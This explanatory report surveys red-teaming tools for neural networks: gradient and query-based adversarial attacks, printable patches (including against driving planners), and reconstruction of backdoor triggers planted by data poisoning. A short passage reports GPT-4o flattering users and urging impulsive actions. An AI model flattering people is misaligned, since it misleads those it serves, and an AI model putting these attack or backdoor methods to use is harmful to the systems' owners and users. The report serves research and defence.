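# Feature-Synthesis and Adversarial-Input Tools for Red Teaming Neural Networks

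## What it means to search for a failure

Red teaming a neural network means searching for inputs that make it fail, in order to understand or fix those failures. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does well on a collection of examples. Nobody writes its rules down, so nobody can read them to find the inputs it will get wrong. People do some red teaming by hand, typing awkward prompts or photographing things from odd angles. Feature-synthesis and adversarial-input tools automate the search by proposing inputs, measuring how the network responds and keeping the ones that push it closer to failing. Feature synthesis means constructing an input, or part of one, that produces a chosen response in a network, rather than taking it from a dataset. An adversarial input is one built or altered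 to make a model misbehave.

The search for failures is older than today's networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists attacks on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. It dates the modern approach to 2013, when two groups independently used calculus on the model itself to find changes to an input that would alter its classification. Researchers have since extended the search from pixels to printed patches, ordinary photographs and prompts for language models.

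### What a test set leaves out

Developers usually measure a model with a test set, a collection of inputs with known right answers that they keep out of training. The test inputs tend to come from the same source as the training inputs. A high score therefore means the model does well on inputs like those, but the test doesn't measure how it does on other kinds.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated the gap with photographs of cows. A commercial image-recognition service correctly labeled a cow in an alpine pasture with near certainty. For a photograph of cows at the seaside, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The service is long out of date, but the example still applies. If every cow in the training and test sets stands on grass, a network that has learned the shape of a cow will get the same score as one that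 has learned "large animal on green background". More pasture photographs would not distinguish the two networks, but a single photograph of a cow on a beach might.

Many tools for interpreting networks share this limit. Saliency methods, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, so they need an image to start from. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that such methods can only describe how a model handles features already in the user's data. They add that a test set can reinforce a bias as well as miss it. If the test photographs are biased in the same way as the training photographs, a model that relies on that bias scores better for it.

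Language models have the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it released the update because its evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

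A set of mathematics and coding questions can't show how a model responds to an angry user who wants agreement, because it doesn't include one. But missing inputs may have been only part of the trouble at OpenAI. Its test conversations could have contained plenty of flattery that nobody was counting. A search can supply inputs that the test set lacks, but somebody first has to decide what to measure.

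### The search objective

Tools that search for failures, in images or in text, all solve some version of one problem:

find *x* in *S* that maximizes score(*f*(*x*)) − *R*(*x*)

Here *f* is the network under test, *x* is an input and *f*(*x*) is the network's response. *S* is the search space, the set of inputs the tool can produce. The score is a number that rises as the response gets closer to the failure the tester is looking for. *R*(*x*) is a penalty on inputs the tester doesn't want, such as a visibly tampered image or a gibberish prompt. If one candidate scores 9 with a penalty of 6, and another scores 7 with a penalty of 1, the search keeps the second.

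In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) treat the search for failures in language models as an optimization problem. Their objective scores a prompt and an output together, with the constraint that the model must produce that output from that prompt. To look for cases where a model switches languages without reason, they add a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is. Engineers who test computer-controlled machines use a similar formula. In the version that the Stanford AI Lab describes, one term measures how close the system is to violating its specification, and a weighted second term favors likely disturbances.

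Four choices turn the formula into a working tool. They are the failure being scored, the search space, the search method and the judge.

The failure can be specific ("the network classifies this dog as a toaster") or open ("the network classifies this dog as anything but a dog"). Either way, the score should have gradations. Suppose the failure is that a language model writes one exact sentence. If the score is one for that sentence and zero for everything else, it gives no indication of whether the search is getting closer. Jones and colleagues add a term for the probability the model assigns to the output, which can rise long before the model writes it.

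The search space determines which failures a tool can find. A tool that only combines real photographs can put a cow on a beach, but it will never return a pattern of invisible noise. Search spaces can be enormous. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Testers can limit the search through either the space or the penalty. To keep changes to an image small, they can restrict *S* to images in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, or they can leave *S* wide and have *R* penalize every change.

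Some tools search by calculating which small change would raise the score most, while others make random changes and keep those that raise it. Some train a second network to propose candidates, and others rank a large set of existing images. Finding no failures does not show that they are absent or rare. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

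The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. This decision is often trivial for an image classifier, since the label is either right or wrong, but for text it can be the hardest part of the design. Jones and colleagues note that even writing an objective that captures the intended behavior can be difficult. When the same automatic rater supplies both the score and the final verdict, a strong search may find inputs that fool the rater and miss the target model's real failures.

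### Logits, activations and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. An image classifier takes in the pixels' brightness values, passes them through a series of layers and produces one raw number, called a logit, for each category. The category with the highest logit is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. Logits of 5 for "cow", 3 for "horse" and 0 for "boat" become roughly 88 percent, 12 percent and under 1 percent.

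A language model works much like a classifier that runs over and over. Given some text, it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these logits to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

An activation is the number that one unit in a network produces for a particular input. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training, so a tool can search for an input that maximizes a chosen unit's activation. It can also compare two images by the activations they cause, which often tracks what the images depict better than comparing pixels does.

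A gradient shows how fast, and in which direction, the score would change if each number in the input increased slightly. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such numbers. A tester who could only send images and read scores would have to change them one at a time to estimate the gradient. A tester with access to the network's internals can compute the whole gradient with a single backward calculation through the layers. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe the simplest search that uses this gradient. It starts from a photograph, computes the gradient of the wrong category's score, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises that score, and repeats until the wrong category scores highest. The slides recommend using the logit as the score rather than the probability. One good reason is that probabilities barely change when they are close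 to zero or one, so the search has almost no gradient to follow.

Text is harder to search than images because tokens can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. For example, no token is a small step from "cow" toward "horse". A gradient can still suggest which replacement tokens to try, but the tool then has to run the model to check whether they work.

### Levels of access

The search methods a tester can use depend on what the model's owner lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) matches techniques to kinds of access, and the table below roughly follows that scheme. The clean reference model in the last row was added for this report.

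| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The predicted label or the generated text | Attacks written by hand, trial-and-error search, attacks prepared on another model |
| Outputs with probabilities | The same, plus logits or probabilities | Search guided by small rises and falls in the score |
| Gradients and activations | The weights and everything computed from them | Gradient-based search, search over internal activations, study of the network's mechanisms |
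| Side information | Training data, or a clean reference model | Tests aimed at gaps in the data, comparison of a suspect model with a sound one |

Each of the first three rows includes the rows above it. Side information is separate from model access, because a tester can have either the weights or the training data without the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats the two as separate. So does *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which counts the time allowed for testing as a third dimension.

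A clean reference model is a network built for the same task as the suspect network and known by the tester to be free of the suspected flaw. Comparing the two can help show what is peculiar to the suspect network. Assuming that the tester has a clean model is generous, because anyone who had one might use it instead of the suspect network.

The names for these levels of access are used inconsistently across the literature. Black-box access means the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and white-box access means access to weights, activations and gradients. Papers disagree about where access to probabilities belongs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues call it "grey-box", as do Charnock and colleagues, while Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks that use confidence scores or logits as black-box. The broader definition of black-box access, which may include scores, is more convenient, provided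 that anyone reporting a black-box attack also says whether it needed them. This matters because a search can use scores to estimate a gradient from many small trials, whereas labels alone provide no information until the label changes.

Outside testers of leading AI systems often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. One way around this is to use a surrogate model, which the tester can inspect, in place of the target. The tester runs a gradient-based search on the surrogate and sends the resulting input to the real system. This approach depends on transfer, meaning that an input found on one model or in one setting also causes the failure in another. The change of setting can be physical, as when a pattern designed on a screen has to work when printed and photographed in poor light.

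### Kinds of failure

An *imperceptible perturbation* alters an image too slightly for a person to notice but still changes the network's answer. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL show a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after faint noise is added. A *local patch* is easy to see but covers only part of the image, like a sticker on an object. A *whole-image style change* leaves the objects in place but alters the texture or coloring of everything, so a street might look carved from wood. *Natural objects in odd combinations* involve nothing artificial. Examples include the cows on the beach and the copy/paste attack, in which pasting one natural image into another causes a misclassification.

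Any of these can be specific to one picture or more general. A universal attack works on any source input, and a class-universal attack works on any input of one class, such as any photograph of a wallet. These definitions are ideals, and Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations less strictly, as ones that cause errors when added to most images.

*Planted triggers* differ from the other kinds because someone creates the flaw deliberately. A trojan, or backdoor, is a flaw planted in a network so that a specific feature, the trigger, causes a specific wrong output. People usually plant one by tampering with a small share of the training data. Casper, Li and colleagues relabeled some training images that already contained a fork, so that the network would learn to label any image with a fork as a cicada. A trigger can be a patch, a style or a natural object, so the input may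 look like any of the kinds above. Vassilev and colleagues stress that a trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise the model would perform visibly worse and its users would grow suspicious. This rarity keeps triggers out of ordinary test sets. Researchers also plant trojans to test search tools, because they then know what the tool should find.

*Rare text behaviors* are outputs that a language model produces only for unusual prompts, though these prompts may look ordinary to a person. Futurism reported that GPT-5 produced a long string of wrong emojis, repeatedly correcting itself, when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. Jones and colleagues worry about more serious cases, such as a model deleting the files on a computer it controls. Such behavior can appear once enough people use the system, even if it is almost absent from the training data, and people have trouble guessing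 which prompts would cause it.

*Hidden dispositions* are tendencies that appear only in certain contexts. GPT-4o's sycophancy was one, since it appeared only when a user had a doubt or a grievance. A single reply is rarely enough to tell whether a model has such a tendency, because a kind answer to one unhappy person may be right. The judge has to compare replies across many conversations, so *x* in the search objective may have to stand for a series of exchanges.

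## Searching over pixels and patches

For an image classifier, the simplest search space is the set of images that look the same as a given photograph. The tester lets every pixel value change by up to a small amount, ε, and searches these images for one the network gets wrong. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε is often set to 8, a change most people would not notice.

### Projected gradient descent

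The standard way to search this space with white-box access is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)) )

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps. *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which takes any value that has left the search space and moves it back to the nearest allowed one. (The method climbs the loss. "Descent" is in the name because climbing a function is the same as descending its negative.)

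The search starts from a random image within the limits. The table shows one later step on four pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 3.

| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 125 | +0.40 | 128 | 128 |
| 64 | 57 | −0.02 | 54 | 56 |
| 200 | 203 | −0.15 | 200 | 200 |
| 250 | 254 | +0.01 | 257 | 255 |

The second value moved too far from its original, so the projection returned it to 64 − 8 = 56. The fourth exceeded the maximum pixel value. The step moved all four values by 3 units, although their gradients differ by a factor of 40. This makes sense because each value has its own limit on how far it can move, and stopping short of that limit would miss a possible increase in the loss.

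Tiny changes to pixel values can alter a prediction because their effects add up. If nudging each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color image shifts a logit by only 0.0001, nudging them all in the right direction shifts it by about 15, which is enough to change most predictions.

A network's loss has many separate peaks, so a search like this could easily get stuck on a low one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at different images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD in a defense called adversarial training, which teaches the network the correct labels for images that PGD finds during training.

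PGD as described is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. For a targeted search, the tester picks a wrong label and raises its probability instead.

### Patches that work anywhere

The result of a PGD search fits one photograph, and somebody has to alter the image file to use it. An adversarial patch avoids both restrictions. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They replaced a small part of the image outright and looked for a single patch *p* that would work on any image, maximizing

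E [ log P( target label | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) ) ]

*A* applies a transformation *t* (a rotation and a change of size) to the patch and pastes it onto image *x* at location *l*. E is the average over random choices of *x*, *l* and *t*. In practice, each step of the search draws a few random combinations, pastes the patch into each image, computes the gradient for the patch's pixels and adjusts them.

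The averaging makes the patch close to universal. Suppose a dark stripe raises the probability of "toaster" on beach photographs and lowers it on kitchen photographs. Over many draws the two effects cancel, so the search favors shapes that raise the probability on nearly every background. The logarithm has a similar effect, since a placement where the target gets a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6 to the average and one where it gets 0.9 contributes −0.1. The search therefore gains most by improving the placements where the patch fails.

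Averaging also explains why the patch can still work after it is printed. A printed sticker's angle and size vary from photograph to photograph, but if the search has already covered a range of angles and sizes, each photograph is roughly one more random draw from that range. Brown and colleagues printed a patch on an ordinary color printer and put it on a table next to a banana. The patch changed a classifier's answer from banana, with 97 percent confidence, to toaster, with 99 percent confidence. In their digital tests, a real picture of a toaster pasted in the same way worked much less well, so the patch's effect did not come only from looking like a toaster.

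This protection covers only the variations included in the average. Brown and colleagues varied position, size and rotation, and they advised readers to keep the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. When they tried the sticker on a phone app whose classifier they had not used in the search, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggested this might be partly because they had not optimized the patch for printing.

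A common way to do so is to add a total variation penalty, which sums the differences between neighboring pixels:

TV(*p*) = Σ ( |*p*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ,ⱼ| + |*p*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ,ⱼ| )

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with values 10, 200, 10, 200 has a total variation of 570, while a row with values 10, 70, 140, 200 covers the same range but has a total variation of only 190. The tester multiplies the sum by a chosen weight and subtracts it from the score, so total variation serves as *R*(*x*) in the general search objective. Printers and cameras blur neighboring dots together, so a pattern that depends on single-pixel contrasts probably won't survive them. Patches with low total variation have broader areas of color. If the weight is too high, the search returns a smooth blob that doesn't fool the network.

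### Searching without the gradient

Under black-box access the tester can't compute a gradient, but can estimate one from the scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with pairs of queries. For each pair, they drew a random pattern *u* the size of the image, then sent one copy of the image with a little of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. The estimate after *n* pairs is

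*g* = (1 / 2*n*σ) · Σ [ P(*y* | *x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − P(*y* | *x* − σ*u*ᵢ) ] · *u*ᵢ

where σ is the size of the nudge and *y* is the target label. If the two copies give "toaster" probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29, the pattern enters the sum with a weight of 0.02. If they give the same probability, it adds nothing. The sum leans toward patterns that help, and the tester can use it in PGD in place of the true gradient. Each pair tests a change to every pixel at once, which is much cheaper than testing pixels one at a time.

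*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, pushes each of its color channels to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the score improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead took about five times as many queries on one network. The proposed explanation is that image networks process small square neighborhoods, so a solid square produces the largest response.

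Labels alone are much harder to work with. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by sending the model many randomly disturbed copies of an image and counting how often the target label came back. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) made better use of each answer by working at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. It sends slightly altered copies of a boundary image, adds up the alterations that produced the wrong label and subtracts the rest. The result approximates the gradient's direction. The attack takes a step in that direction, then moves back toward the original photograph by repeatedly halving the distance until it reaches the boundary again.

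The table gives the number of queries the searches used on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. All the searches could change a pixel value by up to 5 percent of its range.

| What the tester sees | Search | Goal | Queries per successful image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | Paired queries (Ilyas and colleagues) | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% of 1,000 images |
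| Top label and its probability | Paired queries (Ilyas and colleagues) | Chosen label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% of 1,000 images |
| Top label only | Paired queries on a substitute score (Ilyas and colleagues) | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% of 100 images |
| All probabilities | Bandits, an older gradient estimate (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Any wrong label | 394 to 957 (means on three networks) | 96.6% to 98.6%, from 1,000 images |
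| All probabilities | Random squares (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 (means on three networks) | 99.7% to 100%, from 1,000 images |

The last two rows are not comparable with the first three, because reaching any wrong label is much easier than reaching a chosen one. Within each group the differences are large. Hiding the probabilities multiplied the number of queries needed for a targeted attack by more than 200. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 11,550 queries take about six and a half minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours, and by then the owner may well have noticed thousands of nearly identical pictures. Chen and colleagues' method needs fewer queries than earlier label-only searches, so the 2018 figure of 2.7 million is not the minimum.

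A tester with more access to a network does not always find more failures. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry's team had hardened by adversarial training, and they measured the size of changes to an image differently than Mądry's team had in training. One run of PGD, which follows the network's gradients, left its accuracy at 79.6 percent, and 100 restarts lowered it to 59.8 percent. Changing random squares of the image, which requires no gradients, lowered it to 16.7 percent. The network's gradients were uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking, so a tester who relied on them would have thought the network far more robust than it was.

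### Robustness to small changes in 2026

Partly for this reason, researchers now measure robustness with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, which includes the random-square search. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records the results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's entries in July 2026. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the most robust network correctly classified 93.6 percent of ordinary test images and 75.28 percent under attack, with ε = 8. In 2017, the best network by Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 46 percent under their own PGD attacks.

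That is real progress, but the attack still makes the best network misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. None of the CIFAR-10 entries in the review dates from after 2024, so the record was well over a year old. On ImageNet, the 30 robust networks averaged 46.69 percent accuracy under attack, even with ε reduced to 4.

Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each network with a conventionally trained one of the same or similar design and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of all the networks in the review, he had to use a related design, although every match on ImageNet was exact. All these robustness scores are for small changes spread over the whole image, so they can't be used to judge robustness to a patch, which can change a few pixels by any amount.

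### Patches against driving planners

More recently, *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) used patches to attack four driving planners, networks that take in camera images and choose a path for the car. Each planner scores a fixed list of candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score, with no separate safety check afterward. The paper tested the attacks on NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a planner recorded scenes from real drives and simulates where its chosen path would lead.

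Picking the path with the highest score is an all-or-nothing choice, so it provides no useful gradient for the search. During the search, the team replaced it with an average of all the candidate paths, weighted by their scores. Their objective then rewarded paths that continued straight ahead, drifted sideways or braked suddenly. They pasted the patch digitally onto the back of the nearest suitable vehicle, at half the vehicle's apparent width and height, and averaged over random rotations, shifts and changes in size, much as Brown and colleagues had done.

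The attack affected the DiffusionDrive planner most. Across the driving logs in the test, its share of scenes with an unsafe time-to-collision (too few seconds left before the car would hit something) rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. A patch of random colors on the car in front raised it only to 7.1 percent, so most of the effect came from the search rather than from the presence of a patch. Collisions for which the planner was at fault rose from 1.3 to 13.6 percent. The other three planners' unsafe time-to-collision rates rose by between 1.4 and 5.8 percentage points.

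The patch mostly made the planners drive into things ahead of them. In one log that the team examined separately, it raised every planner's collision rate, while the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at 0 percent. That log seems to have been small, since its rates move in steps of 8.33 points, as they would with 12 scenes. Across all the logs, these two failures occurred in roughly 0.1 to 2 percent of scenes, and the patch changed their rates by only about a point.

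The same objective produced a wider range of failures when the team searched over faint changes to every pixel of the front camera's image. DiffusionDrive then left the road in 32 percent of scenes, compared with 2 percent normally. The difference in failures may be due to the search space itself, or it may arise because the team made new pixel changes for each scene, whereas one patch had to work for a whole log.

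The study's "attack success rate" deserves less weight than its collision rates because it counts any drop in the driving score, however small, as a success. Even the random patch succeeded against DiffusionDrive in 45 percent of scenarios, compared with 69 percent for the optimized one. The researchers also had white-box access and tested each patch on the log they had used to make it, so the main figures don't show how well a patch would work on a new road. Pixel changes made for one planner had almost no effect on another with a different design.

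### What a developer can learn from a pixel pattern

If a network fails on cows at the beach, the developer can collect more photographs of cows in unusual places. A faint speckle that makes the network classify a pig as an airliner is harder to act on. It shows that the network is fragile, which the developer probably knew already, but it doesn't resemble anything, so it doesn't suggest what data to collect or which other pictures might go wrong. The developer can use adversarial training, but that treats every small perturbation alike and would have been advisable without the search. A patch is easier to see than a speckle but not much easier to interpret. Making patches with an image generator is an attempt to fix this by limiting the search to things people can recognize.

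Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the speckle is often a real pattern in the data rather than an accident of how the network computes. The pattern helps to predict the label even though people can't see it. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether that is an ear or a faint texture.

They tested this by training a network on images whose labels look wrong to a person. They altered a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, for example, slightly so that an ordinary network called it a cat, and relabeled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set and trained a new network on the result. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. The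 faint pattern added to each training image was the only thing connecting it to its new label, so the pattern must carry information that also holds for unaltered images of that class.

The alterations in that version might have added a trace of something visible, which the network could have learned from. A second version makes this explanation less likely by giving every class one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled cats, for instance. A network that learned visible shapes from this set would call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7 percent.

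The argument would also explain why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that exploits those patterns will work on both. Consistent with this, the network designs that learned best from the relabeled images were also fooled most often by attacks made on the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and they cite constructed examples that exploit no useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether the patterns that other adversarial examples exploit are useful features. It points out that the original experiments extracted these patterns from supervised models, which are trained on labeled examples. The patterns might not help much in a network trained another way.

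The original result still holds for supervised classifiers, and it changes the diagnosis, because the network is doing what its training rewarded. Removing the pattern will probably reduce accuracy somewhat, which fits the losses that Bunzel measured. The result doesn't make the speckle any easier to act on. It also means that if a network relies on patterns nobody can see, a tool that shows only recognizable features will miss part of what drives its decisions.

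## Reconstructing planted triggers

A pixel search on a network with a trojan has a single right answer, unlike a search on an ordinary network, because somebody chose a trigger and trained the network to respond to it. Trigger inversion means working out that trigger from the network without having seen an example of it. A tester who succeeds knows what would set off the failure and can retrain the network to ignore the trigger.

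### The smallest pattern for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that most later work on image classifiers builds on. The tester needs white-box access and a set of correctly labeled clean images, but no poisoned images and no information about the trigger or its target class.

Neural Cleanse relies on a side effect of planting a trojan. In a network without a trojan, a single pasted pattern that makes the network label every image "cat" will probably have to cover a lot of the image. If the network has a trojan that leads to "cat", a pattern no bigger than the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore finds the smallest such pattern for every class and checks whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

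It pastes a pattern *d* onto an image *x* through a mask *m*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*d*

The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, at 0 the pixel stays as it was, and values in between blend the two. A real trigger usually has only zeros and ones in its mask, but the in-between values give the search a gradient to follow. For each class *y*, the tool then minimizes

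*L*( *f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *md*), *y* ) + λ|*m*|

over the clean images. *L* is low when the network puts the altered image in class *y*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight λ balances the two. The software adjusts it during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99 percent of the images to *y*. This turns the adversarial patch around: Brown and colleagues fixed the patch's size and maximized its effect, while Neural Cleanse fixes the effect and minimizes the size.

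### The outlier test

The search returns a mask for every class, trojan or no trojan, so finding one proves nothing. The evidence is in the sizes. Take a network with ten classes whose masks have sizes 20, 88, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 112. The median is 99. The distances from the median, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 79, and their own median is 6.5. This is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is then

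79 / (1.4826 × 6.5) ≈ 8.2

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags the class with the smallest mask. The next smallest mask, 88, has an index of only 1.1. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well here because the outlier inflates it, so the smallest mask would be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the test on six trojaned networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In two of the trojaned networks, the test also flagged some classes that no planted trigger targeted, including 23 in a face recognizer with 1,283 classes. A full scan of that network took 5.2 hours because every class needs its own search. Ending the search early for unpromising classes cut this to 1.3 hours.

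### When the reconstruction differs from the original

Four of the six networks had learned their trojans from training images stamped with a white square. In these, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the real one. On the traffic-sign network, its mask had a size of 14.7, against 16 for the real trigger. The other two networks came from an attack that designs the trigger to excite particular units inside the network. In these, the reconstructed trigger still set off the trojan, but it appeared elsewhere in the image and was far smaller than the real one, with a size of 311 against 3,481 in one case.

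A repair based on a reconstruction like that can fail against the real trigger. In the same network, Wang, Yao and colleagues switched off the 30 percent of units in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate on test images fell to 10.1 percent, but the real trigger's stayed at 87.3 percent. Retraining worked better: they pasted the reconstructed trigger onto some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained briefly on the result, which lowered the real trigger's success rate to 3.7 percent. For the four white-square networks, retraining on clean images alone left the trigger working at least 93 percent of the time. Adding the reconstructed trigger to some of those images brought this below 7 percent, so the reconstruction was useful even where it wasn't exact.

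The outlier test has weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. On traffic signs, it stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, because the mask was then no smaller than those of the clean classes. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trojans. The search still recovered those triggers, but they were no longer outliers. A trojan that affects images of only one class takes more work to find, because the tester has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 1,806 searches for 43 classes.

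### What TABOR adds

Adversarial patches are pasted patterns that can fool a network nobody has tampered with, so a search for planted triggers will also find these natural weaknesses. *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied the false triggers that Neural Cleanse returned. These triggers tended to be too large, and most worked less reliably than planted ones. Even the correct reconstructions included extra pixels around the real trigger.

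Their tool, TABOR, penalizes large masks more heavily and then prunes what is left. It pastes the reconstructed trigger onto clean images and searches for the smallest part of those images that still gets them classified as the target. Anything in the trigger outside that part goes. (An earlier form of TABOR also penalized scattered masks and masks that covered the main object.) TABOR then replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score:

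*A* = log( (|*m*| − |*m̂*|) / *n* ) − log *s*

Here *m̂* is the mask after pruning, *n* is the number of pixels in the image and *s* is the share of images that the trigger sends to the target class. A planted trigger should lose little in pruning and nearly always succeed, so it should score low. In an image of 1,024 pixels, a mask that shrinks from 70 to 60 and always works scores −4.6, while one that shrinks from 300 to 100 and works 70 percent of the time scores −1.3.

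Guo and colleagues trained 20 trojaned networks on ImageNet photographs, varying the trigger's shape, size and position. Neural Cleanse identified the right class in 2 networks and missed the trojan in the other 18. TABOR identified the right class in all 20, though in 4 it also flagged a class with no trojan. Applying the new score to Neural Cleanse's own reconstructions gave 15 correct results, so most of the improvement came from the score. The reconstructions remained rough. On a scale where 1 means the reconstructed mask matches the real one exactly, TABOR averaged 0.42 and Neural Cleanse 0.11.

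Both tools paste the same pattern in the same place on every image, and both reward small masks. This works for a sticker but not for a trigger that gives the whole image a warm tint or bends it slightly. Such a trigger changes nearly every pixel by an amount that depends on the original image, so no single *m* and *d* can describe it, and a mask large enough to cover the change would replace the whole photograph.

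### Triggers in feature space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, applied the mask to activations instead of pixels. They trained networks with six kinds of trojan and examined the activations in a late layer. A tint or a warp changes each photograph differently, but the activations most involved in the trojan had similar values for most triggered images. The other activations still varied with the image's content.

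Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at that layer into a first part *g*, which turns an image into activations, and a second part *h*, which turns activations into a label. It minimizes

*L*( *h*((1 − *m*)·*g*(*x*) + *m*·*t*), *y* )

where *m* now selects activations and *t* holds the values they should take. A bare search for *m* and *t* could return values that no image produces. To prevent this, the method trains a small image-to-image network *F* at the same time, which plays the part of the trigger, and sets *t* to the average of the selected activations over images that *F* has altered. Three limits keep the search in check: *F* may change an image only slightly, the selected activations must be nearly the same for all altered images, and *m* must be small. If the reconstructed trojan sends more than 80 percent of images to the target class, FeatureRE reports the network as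 trojaned.

The tester needs white-box access and a few clean images of each class, much as with Neural Cleanse. Across four datasets and seven attacks, FeatureRE correctly classified an average of 93 percent of networks as clean or trojaned. Results on warping triggers show why the change of space mattered. Of 20 traffic-sign networks, half of them trojaned, FeatureRE classified 18 correctly and TABOR classified 10, the number expected from chance.

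FeatureRE still assumes that the attacker's trigger changes the image only to a limited degree, because it restricts how much *F* may change the image. A style strong enough to repaint the picture could exceed that limit. FeatureRE's result is also harder to interpret than a sticker, because the tester gets a network that alters images and has to compare pictures before and after to work out what the trigger is.

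### A competition in locating triggers

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that tested detection and reconstruction separately. The organizers made the trojans harder to find than usual by starting from clean networks and keeping the trojaned versions similar to them.

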